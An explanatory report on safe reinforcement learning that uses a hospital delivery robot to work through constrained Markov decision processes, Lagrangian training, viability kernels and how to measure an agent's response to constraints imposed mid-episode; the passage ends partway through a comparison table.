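# Reinforcement-Learning Agents and Constraints That Appear in the Middle of an Episode

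## Agents, episodes and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) respond, and the agent receives a number, the reward, based on how well things went. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers have applied the method to areas such as games, robotics, finance and data center cooling.

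Some requirements are awkward to express through reward alone. If a robot must stay off a wet floor, a faster delivery should not make up for driving across it. Safe reinforcement learning therefore keeps such requirements, called constraints, separate from the reward. Designers usually fix the constraints before training, but a constraint can also take effect while a trained agent is partway through a task. For example, a region may close, a speed limit may drop, an allowance may shrink, or an action may start to require someone's approval. This case is harder, mostly because of how training works.

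### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicine from its pharmacy to a ward 12 metres down a corridor. The robot advances one metre per time step. Its *state* is the description of its situation that it uses to choose what to do, here its position and speed. An *action* is a move it can make, such as going forward, stopping or turning into a side passage. An *episode* is one delivery from start to finish.

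The hospital gives a reward of −1 for every time step and +20 on arrival. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a straight run earns 20 − 12 = 8. Many methods also shrink later rewards using a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. The corridor example uses $\gamma = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

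The robot chooses its actions using a *policy*, written $\pi$, which gives each action a probability in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. The problem the robot faces is a Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define by the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the length of an episode, the reward function, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

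Developers usually freeze a policy once training ends. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes a typical training loop. The computer runs the current policy, estimates its return and its violations, adjusts the network, and repeats until the results settle and the policy is finished. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained for 40 million time steps in episodes of 1,000 steps, or about 40,000 episodes. The first 500 updates used about 7 million steps, or about 14,000 per update.

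If a new rule appears when the delivery robot is at metre six, the robot has six steps left. A frozen network does not change in that time, and even if the network kept learning at anything like the rate above, the robot would finish the delivery long before the network's first adjustment. The robot would also have to drive onto a newly forbidden stretch of floor, probably many times, to learn from experience that it is forbidden. Within a single episode, then, a trained agent can respond to a new rule only with behavior that its policy already contains, or with help from some mechanism outside the policy.

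### Adding a constraint

Suppose a spill leaves six metres of the corridor wet. The hospital assigns a *cost* of 1 to every time step the robot spends on wet floor and 0 to every other step. A side passage avoids the spill but adds three steps. The straight route has a return of 8 and a total cost of 6, while the side passage has a return of 5 and a total cost of 0. The hospital limits the average total cost per delivery to 2.

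This is a constrained Markov decision process: an ordinary Markov decision process with a cost function and a cost limit added. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy, $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $d$ for the cost limit. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

"Expected" means the average over many episodes, so the best solution with these two routes is for the robot to choose randomly at the junction, going straight with probability 1/3 and taking the side passage with probability 2/3. Its average cost is then exactly 2 and its average return is 6.

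An engineer might try to get the same result by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each wet step. In the corridor, any penalty below 0.5 makes the straight route better every time, and any penalty above 0.5 makes the side passage better every time. The right penalty depends on both routes, which nobody has measured before training starts. Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty along with the policy. It gives each policy the score

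$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ acts as a price on each unit of cost. Training raises the score by changing the policy, and after each round it also changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + K\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

The step size $K$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. While the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and $\lambda$ rises, and it falls once the cost drops below the limit.

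With $K = 0.05$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0, the straight route scores 8 and the side passage 5, so the robot goes straight. This exceeds the limit by 4 and raises $\lambda$ by 0.2. After three such rounds, $\lambda$ is 0.6. The straight route now scores 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 and the side passage 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2, so the robot switches. Its cost drops to 0, which is 2 under the limit, so $\lambda$ starts to fall by 0.1 a round. The two routes tie when $\lambda$ reaches 0.5. At 0.4 the straight route scores higher again, and the cycle repeats. If the robot keeps to the side passage at the tie, it goes straight in one round out of three. The average cost over the cycle then equals the limit, even though one policy in three exceeds it.

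A neural network shifts more gradually than this, but the same swings appear in practice. Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate or overshoot the limit in most of the environments they tried from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Drawing on control engineering, they explained that the standard update always arrives late because it reacts only to the accumulated excess. They damped the swings by adding a term for the current excess and another for the rate at which cost is growing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a delayed multiplier that penalizes too little and then far too much, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to smooth it. Lagrangian methods nonetheless dominate safe reinforcement learning among algorithms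 that do not learn a model of their environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). One common variant combines them with entropy regularization, a training bonus for varied behavior.

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) starts its multipliers at zero and updates them after every episode. Its analysis assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin. If every available policy exceeded a constraint's limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint would keep increasing.

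### One cost function and one limit

$\lambda$ and $d$ are used only during training. The network that the hospital then installs ordinarily takes only the state as input. The constraint has shaped the network's weights, but it is not one of the inputs. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) points out that actions should intuitively depend on the constraint, yet in the usual setup they do not.

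So the policy fits the cost function and the limit that its designers used in training. If the hospital cuts the limit on average cost from 2 to 1, the robot should go straight in one delivery out of six. The installed policy still goes straight in one out of three, so its average cost is twice the new limit. If the spill moves to the side passage, the same policy sends the robot there in two deliveries out of three, because the old cost function assigned that passage zero cost.

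Experiments commonly keep the cost limit fixed throughout each episode. Stooke and colleagues trained separately for limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 on the same task, and Sootla and colleagues used baseline policies trained separately for limits of 40, 60 and 80.

Such policies have limited flexibility. Safety Gym usually places hazards at random in each episode, and the robot senses them with a coarse imitation of a laser scanner. A policy trained this way can steer around a familiar kind of hazard in an unfamiliar place, because the hazard's position is part of the state. It can respond to a change in what counts as a hazard, or in how much contact the rules permit, only if its input reveals that change.

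Safety guarantees are also limited to the constraint in the problem the algorithm was designed to solve. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that aim for safety once training has converged from algorithms that also guarantee it during training, and the limitation applies to both.

### Every step or in total, on average or every time

The corridor limit applies to a total, and only on average. Constraints can be stricter on both counts.

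A cumulative constraint limits the sum of costs over an episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose energy use before the next charging station must stay below what its battery holds. An instantaneous, or step-wise, constraint must hold at every time step, as a speed limit does, so moving slowly later does not make up for speeding. Satisfying a step-wise constraint can require planning ahead, because a robot may be within the limit now but unable to brake in time to stay within it. Control theorists call the set of states from which a constraint can be satisfied indefinitely its viability kernel. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most methods for constrained Markov decision processes work with cumulative costs.

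Either type of limit can apply to the average over many episodes or to every single one. Writing $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$ and $d_t$ for a limit on that step gives four combinations:

| Requirement | Formula | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Total, on average | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$ | Wet steps average at most 2 per delivery |
| Total, in every run | $\Pr[\sum_t c_t \le d] = 1$ | No delivery has more than 2 wet steps |
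| Every step, on average | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t$ for all $t$ | At each step, speed averaged over deliveries stays under the limit |
| Every step, in every run | $\Pr[c_t \le d_t] = 1$ for all $t$ | The robot never exceeds the speed limit |

The first two rows differ more than they appear to. Under the average limit of 2, two out of three deliveries have a cost of 0, and the third has a cost of 6, three times the limit. If the limit must hold in every run, the robot has to use the side passage every time, and its return falls from 6 to 5. Wachi and colleagues write that requirements on every run usually bring more safety and less reward.

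*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example that isolates the difference between limiting damage in every episode and limiting it on average. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If the limit is 5 units in every episode, the best policy is to go left exactly five times and then right. If the limit is 5 units on average, the best policy is to go left with probability 5/6 each time. At that probability, about a third of episodes do more than 5 units of damage, and some do far more.

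The example also shows that an agent under an every-run limit must track its remaining budget, the part of the cost limit not yet used. Even when the agent is in the same place, the right action depends on how much damage it has already done. Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on the total cost is equivalent to requiring that the cost of each step not exceed the budget remaining at that step. A delivery robot with a limit of 2 that has already taken two wet steps has a remaining budget of 0, so its next step must be dry.

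Larger simulations show the same gap between the average and the single run. In one Safety Gym task, Sootla and colleagues set a fixed cost limit of 20. A Lagrangian version of a standard algorithm averaged 19.21, which appears to meet the limit, but its 90th percentile was 52, so at least one episode in ten exceeded two and a half times the limit. Their own method, which enforces the limit on every run and adds the remaining budget to the state, averaged 0.19 with slightly less reward. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because an agent trained with no constraint averaged 16.18, so the limit placed almost no restriction on average cost. The figures also come from episodes during training rather than from finished policies. Still, the 90th percentile matters more than the average to anyone near the agent.

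A limit on probability, such as "at most 5% of deliveries touch the wet floor", falls between the average and the guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives such a limit from an ordinary expected cost. If $\delta$ is the permitted probability and the episode has $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, each safe step has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, the total equals the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most $\delta$. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still fail the expected-cost constraint. A robot that crosses the spill in 4% of deliveries meets the 5% limit, but with six wet steps per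 crossing, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.24, well above the 0.05 allowed.

Some formulations let the limit vary within an episode. The time index on $d_t$ in the table allows this, and Wachi and colleagues mention a speed limit that changes during a drive. However, the sequence of limits is part of the problem the algorithm solves. A policy trained on a known schedule can slow down before the lower limit begins. An agent that learns of the limit only when it applies is in a different situation.

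That second situation is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an agent met in training and those it meets in use. A robot trained in an empty corridor faces such a shift when it works among trolleys, and so does a robot given a rule that never appeared in its training.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, Tomashevskiy (2026) observes that most safe reinforcement learning assumes an unchanging environment, and that it is often unclear how far the original constraints hold during and after a shift. His formal model treats each episode as a separate, unchanging decision process, with changes only between episodes. A rule that changes at metre six fits this model only if a new episode begins there, with the robot already rolling and perhaps already on the floor that the rule now forbids.

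## What a mid-episode constraint is, and how much violation is unavoidable

A mid-episode constraint takes effect while an episode is already under way. To describe one, we need the time step at which it takes effect (the *onset*, written $\tau$), the new requirement, and what the agent learns about it. From $\tau$ onward, breaking the new requirement adds to the agent's costs. Nothing resets at $\tau$, so the agent still has the position and speed that resulted from its earlier actions.

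Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent a constraint as a set of forbidden state-action pairs. Closing a stretch of floor forbids every action in the states located there, and a ban on reversing forbids one action in every state. A new approval requirement also fits this definition, as long as the state records whether the approval has arrived. Lowering a cost limit is different because it shrinks the remaining budget without forbidding any particular pair.

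An *announced* constraint appears in the agent's input at onset, for example as a closed area on the robot's map. An *unannounced* constraint does not change the input, so the agent must infer the rule from other evidence. A partial announcement, such as an alarm, signals that some rule has changed but not which one. A warning before onset makes the case easier because it gives the agent time to prepare.

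### Other changes that an agent can meet

Researchers study several kinds of change that resemble a new constraint.

| What changes | Corridor example | What the old policy gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The floor ahead closes | Which outcomes are violations |
| Dynamics | The floor becomes slippery | Where its actions lead |
| Reward | Another ward needs the medicine | Which outcomes are worth reaching |
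| Action noise | A worn wheel sometimes slips | Which action actually takes place |
| Task | The next delivery starts elsewhere | Possibly any of these, but from a fresh start |

A single event can both add a constraint and change the dynamics. A spill, for example, may close one stretch of floor and make the next slippery. A change in dynamics can also cause a violation without any new rule. A vehicle moving at speed $v$ and braking at rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2a)$. Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², and is 3 m from floor that has been off limits all along. It needs 2 m to stop. If the surface becomes slippery and braking drops to 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 m and slides 1 m into the forbidden area.

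Much of the work on safety in changing environments concerns changes in dynamics. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a simulated running robot loses or regains a leg every million time steps. The agent knows when each change happens and keeps training afterward, while its speed limit stays at 3.2096 m/s. The benchmark tests whether an agent can relearn to obey the same limit after its body changes, and it allows far more time for this than a single episode would.

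*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) tests policies under stronger action noise than in training. The policies receive only the state, so their input does not include the noise level, and the forbidden states stay the same. Success in such a test is at most indirect evidence about how a policy would handle newly forbidden states.

In other work the change happens between episodes. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) varies traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise in a driving simulator, but keeps them constant within each episode. The agent infers these conditions from its first few moves and forecasts the conditions of later episodes. The paper reports substantially fewer collisions. The goal of avoiding collisions stays the same throughout.

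The formal model in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) does allow changes within an episode. Its "context" can change at any time step and can affect dynamics, rewards, costs or the validity of a constraint. The paper also distinguishes between an agent that keeps following an outdated constraint and one that has the right constraint but too little time to carry it out. The second failure is possible even if the agent receives a perfect announcement.

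### An unexpected time or an unfamiliar constraint

An onset can come at an unpredictable moment without being a distribution shift. Suppose that floor closures happened at random times during training and that the robot's map always shows them. Write $z_t$ for the description of the constraint in force at step $t$. It might be "none" until onset and "closed from metre 7 to metre 9" afterward. Now add this description to the state:

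$$\tilde s_t = (s_t, z_t), \qquad \tilde c(\tilde s_t, a_t) = c_{z_t}(s_t, a_t).$$

The cost function $\tilde c$ is fixed, because the state now includes the part that changes. The chance of a closure at each step becomes one of the transition probabilities. The result is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process in which a closure is a random event, like a trolley rolling into the corridor. It resembles the time-varying limits that Wachi and colleagues describe, except that the schedule is random and the agent sees it only as it unfolds. An optimal policy responds to a closure and also accounts beforehand for the possibility of one.

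The argument is correct, but its premises are demanding. Training has to cover the onsets that the agent will meet, and at the right frequency. If closures in training always happen in the first three metres, the agent may know the rule but has not practised applying it at metre six. Closures in 10% of training deliveries also favour more cautious driving than closures in 1%. If the real frequency differs from the one in training, the robot will be too slow or too fast before onset, even if its response afterward is perfect.

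The agent must also receive the complete description $z_t$ on time. When the constraint is unannounced, the robot receives the same input on open and closed floor, although it should act differently on each.

The argument fails more completely when the constraint is unfamiliar. A robot trained with closures up to 1 m long may or may not cope with a 3 m closure, because a neural network's behavior outside its training range is hard to predict. If every constraint in training concerned floor space, the robot's input may have no way to represent a rule that a nurse must approve each trip through a certain door.

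The enlarged state must contain everything that affects what happens next. If closures always last 30 seconds, it must include the time since the closure began. If a limit applies to every run, the state must also include the remaining budget.

Training may also fail to solve a well-posed problem if constraints appear too rarely. The simulated four-legged robot described earlier trained for about 40,000 episodes. If a constraint appeared in one episode out of 1,000, the robot would encounter only about 40 such episodes in training. Designers can make constraints appear more often in training, but unless they correct for the change, the policy will be optimized for the training frequency instead of the real one.

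A limit on average cost can allow a policy to violate a rare constraint every time it appears. Suppose a closure occurs in 1% of deliveries, and a robot that ignores it spends six steps on closed floor, each with a cost of 1. The average cost per delivery is 0.06. If the hospital's limit is an average of 2, and the only other route is slower, the best policy ignores every closure. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object more generally that constrained Markov decision processes often permit some positive average cost, which does not suit a constraint that must hold in every state.

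The hospital could instead apply the limit only to deliveries in which a closure occurs, or require zero violations in every run. But if the floor directly in front of a moving robot can close at any time, only a robot that never moves can guarantee zero violations. So some violation may remain even when a constraint's onset involves no distribution shift.

### The viability kernel

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a system can be in a state where it has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing. Such states lie outside the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever. When the constraint is to avoid collisions, roboticists call the states outside the kernel "inevitable collision states", a term that *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies to aircraft near the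 ground.

For a robot driving straight toward closed floor at distance $x$, the kernel has a simple formula. The robot is inside it if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le x.$$

Some driving rules approximate this boundary. In Tomashevskiy's forecasting paper, a car moving at speed $v$ must keep a gap of $d_0 + hv$, where $d_0$ is a fixed distance and $h$ a fixed time. With $d_0 = 0$ and $h$ = 1 s, a robot at 2 m/s would need a gap of 2 m, which is its stopping distance if it brakes at 1 m/s². At 1 m/s, the rule requires a gap of 1 m, although the robot could stop in 0.5 m.

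Adding a constraint either shrinks the kernel or leaves it unchanged. An agent inside the old kernel just before onset may be outside the new one just after, without having moved.

#### Working backward from the forbidden states

Scobee and Sastry give a procedure for finding the states that a new constraint rules out. As an example, suppose the corridor is divided into cells and the robot can move at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the robot can keep its speed or change it by one, then moves at the new speed. Now some of the floor ahead closes.

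The procedure first removes every action that takes the robot onto closed floor. A robot at speed 2 in the last free cell can slow only to speed 1, which still carries it onto the closed floor, so it has no permitted action left. Any action that leads to this state makes a violation certain, so the procedure removes those actions as well.

This affects states further back. A robot at speed 3 with two free cells ahead can slow to speed 2 and land in the last free cell. The first pass keeps this action because the cell is open. The second pass removes it because the robot would arrive at speed 2 and have no permitted action from there. The original state then has no permitted action either. The procedure repeats until a pass removes nothing.

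| Speed | 0 free cells ahead | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 2 | Out in pass 1 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 3 | Out in pass 1 | Out in pass 1 | Out in pass 2 | Stays |

The states that stay form the viability kernel. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the same recursion for continuous states. Let $\mathcal{K}_0$ be the states that satisfy the constraint now. Then

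$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \mathcal{K}_k \cap \{s : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{K}_k \text{ with probability } 1\}.$$

Each $\mathcal{K}_k$ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. Wang and Zhang prove that these sets shrink to the viability kernel if the initial safe set is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously.

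Definitions of the kernel differ on whether it includes a robot that is already on the floor when the floor closes. Wang and Zhang count the present moment, so they exclude this robot. Massiani and colleagues count only from the next step, so they include it if it can leave in one move and stay away. For a mid-episode constraint, the choice of definition determines whether that first moment counts as a violation.

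#### When outcomes are random

The requirement of probability 1 is strict. Suppose each attempt to slow down fails 1% of the time and leaves the speed unchanged. A robot at speed 3 with three free cells ahead must slow successfully three times in a row, which happens with probability $0.99^3$, or about 97%. Because this is less than 1, the state is no longer in the kernel.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a kernel that requires safety only with probability $1 - \delta$ and only over a finite number of steps. The same state can be in the kernel when $\delta$ = 5% and outside it when $\delta$ = 1%. Ganai and colleagues estimate the probability of a violation from each state instead of using a fixed cutoff. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) keeps the strict requirement but works backward from the end of the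 episode, with a separate set of dangerous states for each time step, so a state can be acceptable with two steps left but unacceptable with ten.

#### Finding the kernel in practice

The braking formula is unusually convenient. *VBOC* (2023), a paper on robot arms, describes computing viability kernels as extremely challenging for nonlinear problems. The classical method divides the state space into a grid. A robot arm with six joints has 12 state variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, so 100 grid values per variable would give $10^{24}$ states.

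Researchers often train neural networks to approximate the kernel instead. Wang and Zhang note that when their recursion wrongly excludes a state, the error is permanent and can spread to the states that lead there, whereas later passes can still remove a state that was wrongly kept. If the estimated kernel is too small, anyone judging the agent will mistake some preventable violations for inevitable ones.

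#### What guarantees assume

Several methods are meant to keep an agent safe while conditions change, but their assumptions tend to exclude an agent that ends up outside the kernel. The second Tomashevskiy paper guarantees a permitted action only if the set of permitted actions is not empty or a feasible fallback exists. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) limits how much the constraint may vary from one step to the next, and a sudden closure can exceed that limit.

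*Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (2026) deals with systems that switch between modes of operation. Its guarantee relies on a set of states that lies within the feasible set of every mode, and on enough time between switches. Similar reasoning could apply to the robot. If closures can appear no closer than 1.5 m ahead, a robot that never exceeds $\sqrt{3}$ m/s, about 1.73 m/s, can stop in time. This requires knowing in advance which closures are possible.

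### Unavoidable and avoidable violation

The backward procedure finds the states where an agent can no longer comply, but it does not rank the actions available in them. For example, a robot that can no longer stay off the closed floor can still brake or keep driving, and these actions have different consequences.

Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². The floor closes 1.5 m ahead, and each metre driven on closed floor has a cost of 1. The robot needs 2 m to stop, so it covers at least 0.5 m of closed floor. If it also takes 0.5 s to react, it travels 1 m before braking and ends up 1.5 m past the boundary. Only the 1 m added by the reaction time was avoidable.

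In general, let $c'$ be the cost function of the new constraint and $T$ the last step of the episode. The *unavoidable violation* is the least expected cost that any policy could achieve from the state at onset:

$$U(s_\tau) = \min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Bigl[\sum_{t=\tau}^{T} c'(s_t, a_t)\Bigr].$$

The *avoidable violation* of a policy $\pi$ is everything beyond that:

$$A_\pi(s_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=\tau}^{T} c'(s_t, a_t)\Bigr] - U(s_\tau).$$

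This report uses the split for bookkeeping, and it is not an established measure. For a given constraint, $U$ depends only on the state at onset, which results from the agent's earlier behavior, while $A_\pi$ depends on how the agent responds to the constraint. $A_\pi$ cannot be negative on average, although a single lucky run may have less violation than $U$.

The total alone can give the wrong impression of a response. The next table compares two speeds, with and without the delay, when the floor closes 1.5 m ahead.

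| Speed at onset | Reaction delay | Unavoidable | Avoidable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | None | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s | None | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 0 m | 0.375 m | 0.375 m |

The slow robot with a delay covers less closed floor than the fast robot without one, even though its response is worse. An engineer who saw only the totals might copy the slow robot's controller by mistake.

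#### The choice of cost

A falling speed limit also causes unavoidable violation. If the limit drops from 2 m/s to 1 m/s while the robot is driving at 2 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² takes one second to reach the new limit. If each second above the limit counts as 1 unit of violation, every policy incurs at least 1 unit. A reaction delay of 0.5 s adds 0.5 units of avoidable violation.

If the cost were instead the largest excess over the limit, a robot that brakes at once would receive the same score as one that never brakes. For both, the largest excess is the 1 m/s at onset, which the robot cannot avoid.

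The same issue appears in algorithms designed for states outside the kernel. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) values each state by the worst future violation under the policy that minimizes that violation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same kind of value to identify states in which a violation is inevitable, and in those states it aims to reduce the size of future violations. Ganai and colleagues object that minimizing only the worst violation lets an agent accumulate any number of smaller ones and does not ensure that the agent returns to compliance.

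Their method minimizes the discounted sum of costs once the agent is outside the kernel, an objective formally close to $U$. They prove that in deterministic environments the optimal policy will bring the agent back into the kernel if any policy can, as long as the discount factor is close enough to 1. This condition matters because discounting can favor delaying a cost even when the delay makes it larger. At $\gamma = 0.99$, two units of cost 100 steps from now count as about 0.73, which is less than one unit now.

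Even the best action can depend on what the cost measures. Suppose the closed stretch is only 0.8 m long. If the cost is metres driven on closed floor, the robot should brake, because it then covers 0.5 m instead of 0.8 m. If the cost is seconds spent there, the robot should drive straight through at 2 m/s, which takes 0.4 s, whereas braking and reversing out would take 2 s. A wet floor and a radiation leak might call for different costs, so the hospital has to decide what to limit before anyone can calculate how much violation was unavoidable.

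#### What "any policy" includes

The minimum in $U$ also depends on which policies are included. They should share the agent's body, sensors and computing hardware. If the robot's sensors take 0.1 s to deliver an updated map, no policy can react sooner, so the 0.2 m the robot travels in that time at 2 m/s is unavoidable. If the delay comes from a slow neural network and a faster one would run on the same hardware, that distance is avoidable.

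An agent that receives no announcement of a constraint cannot be expected to match the minimum violation, because that minimum is taken over every policy, including one that brakes at the right moment by chance. Some of the agent's "avoidable" violation therefore comes from not knowing about the constraint in advance, and only an announcement could remove it. For a fair comparison, agents should receive the same information at the same time.

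### The price of driving more slowly

An agent can reduce the unavoidable part of the violation only before the constraint appears, and doing so usually lowers its reward. At 1.5 m/s the robot stops in 1.125 m, short of floor that closes 1.5 m ahead. But a 10 m trip then takes 6.67 s instead of the 5 s it takes at 2 m/s, and the robot is slower on every trip, whether or not the floor closes.

Suppose the hospital considers one entry onto closed floor as bad as a delay of 50 s, and let $p$ be the chance of a closure during a trip. Driving at 2 m/s adds an expected penalty of $50p$ seconds, while slowing down costs 1.67 s. Slowing down is worthwhile when

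$$50p > 1.67, \quad \text{or } p > 3.3\%.$$

The robot does not have to slow down that much. At 1.73 m/s it can just stop within 1.5 m, and the trip takes only 0.77 s longer than at full speed. Slowing to this speed is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds about 1.5%.

Both figures assume that the robot reacts immediately. At 1.5 m/s it has 0.375 m to spare, which it covers in 0.25 s, so if it takes longer than that to react, it still enters the closed floor. Avoiding a violation can therefore require both caution before the constraint appears and a quick response afterward.

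The figures also assume that the floor always closes exactly 1.5 m ahead. If the distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 m, a robot at 2 m/s fails to stop in time in half of all closures, and a robot at 1.5 m/s fails in 28%. Slowing to 1.5 m/s then prevents an entry in only about 22% of closures, so it is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds about 15%. To choose a speed, the hospital needs to estimate how far ahead closures happen as well as how often.

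Vehicle regulation already makes a similar distinction. UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the regulation uses two models of a human driver to classify motorway scenarios as preventable or unpreventable. An automated vehicle must avoid an accident in a preventable scenario and can only reduce its severity in an unpreventable one. Both models assume that the driver either brakes fully on identifying a danger or does not react.

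The paper compares these models with two others, including one of its own that brakes gently in anticipation, as a defensive driver would. The danger in these scenarios comes from traffic, and the requirement to avoid a collision never changes, but anticipation still greatly reduces the number of accidents that count as unpreventable, as the braking example would suggest. The anticipating model also did better than the other three on real traffic data. A proposal to amend the regulation included this model, which would hold automated vehicles to a higher standard.

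## How the response to a sudden constraint is tested

A useful test separates avoidable from unavoidable violation, without letting the agent learn the new rule along the way. In a simulator that can save a state and return to it, experimenters can do this in six steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that no training takes place during the test.
2. Draw the onset step at random for each episode.
3. Run the episode up to onset, save the complete state, impose the constraint and let the agent continue. Record whether the agent received an announcement.
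4. Return to the saved state and let the same agent continue without the constraint.
5. Return to it again and run a policy that only tries to minimize violation.
6. Renumber the steps so that onset is step 0 in every run, and only then average over runs.

Starting the constraint at the same step in every episode would test too few situations. If the floor always closed at step six, the test would cover the delivery robot moving at full speed in mid-corridor, but never turning or braking. The timing should not depend on the agent's behavior either, because a closure that occurred only when the robot slowed down would make every robot look careful.

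The run without the constraint shows how much reward the agent would otherwise have collected. Applying the new cost function to that run afterward also shows how much an agent that ignores the rule would violate it. In the braking example, the fast robot with a reaction delay covered 1.5 m of closed floor, when the minimum possible was 0.5 m. If the closed stretch is 3 m long, a robot that ignored the closure would cover all of it, so the fast robot avoided 1.5 m of the 2.5 m it could have avoided, or 60%. Both runs should have the same chance events, such as trolleys appearing at the same times, or luck will account for part of the difference.

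For the braking robot, a formula gives the minimum violation. In most simulators, experimenters would have to search for it or train a separate policy solely to minimize violation. That policy may miss the true minimum, in which case the estimate of unavoidable violation is too high and the tested agent looks better than it is.

Even an imperfect estimate of the best achievable performance is better than none, because some constraints limit an agent more than others. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) changes the forbidden areas between phases of training, freezes the networks for evaluation, and measures how often agents reach a goal safely. If the forbidden areas block the whole path, the best achievable rate is zero, so the paper warns against comparing rates across different layouts.

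### What to measure

Let $c'_t$ be the cost under the new constraint at step $t$, with onset at $\tau$ and the end of the episode at $T$. Five measures cover most of what matters:

- *Early violation* is the cost in the first $k$ steps, $\sum_{t=\tau}^{\tau+k-1} c'_t$. Experimenters should choose $k$ before they see the results.
- *Peak violation* is the largest cost at any one step, $\max_{t\ge\tau} c'_t$.
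- *Steps until compliance* is the smallest $n$ for which $c'_t = 0$ at every step from $\tau+n$ onward. An agent that complies for one step and then relapses has not yet complied.
- *Total cost after onset* is $\sum_{t=\tau}^{T} c'_t$.
- *Task return lost* is the reward after onset in the run without the constraint, minus the reward after onset in the run with it. It exposes a robot that avoids violations by stopping for good.

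When the cost limit is cut mid-episode, the quantity to track is the cost beyond the remaining budget, because cost by itself is not a violation.

An invented example shows why one number is not enough to measure the response to a sudden constraint. Two delivery vans drive for 100 steps. At step 51 the speed limit falls from 50 to 30 km/h, and the cost at each step is the van's speed above the limit. Each van can slow by at most 5 km/h per step and earns a reward of 1 per km/h at every step. Van A is driving at 50 km/h and brakes as hard as it can. Van B is driving at 31 km/h and does not react.

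| Measure | Van A | Van B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per step, whole episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early violation, first 4 steps | 50 | 4 |
| Peak violation | 20 | 1 |
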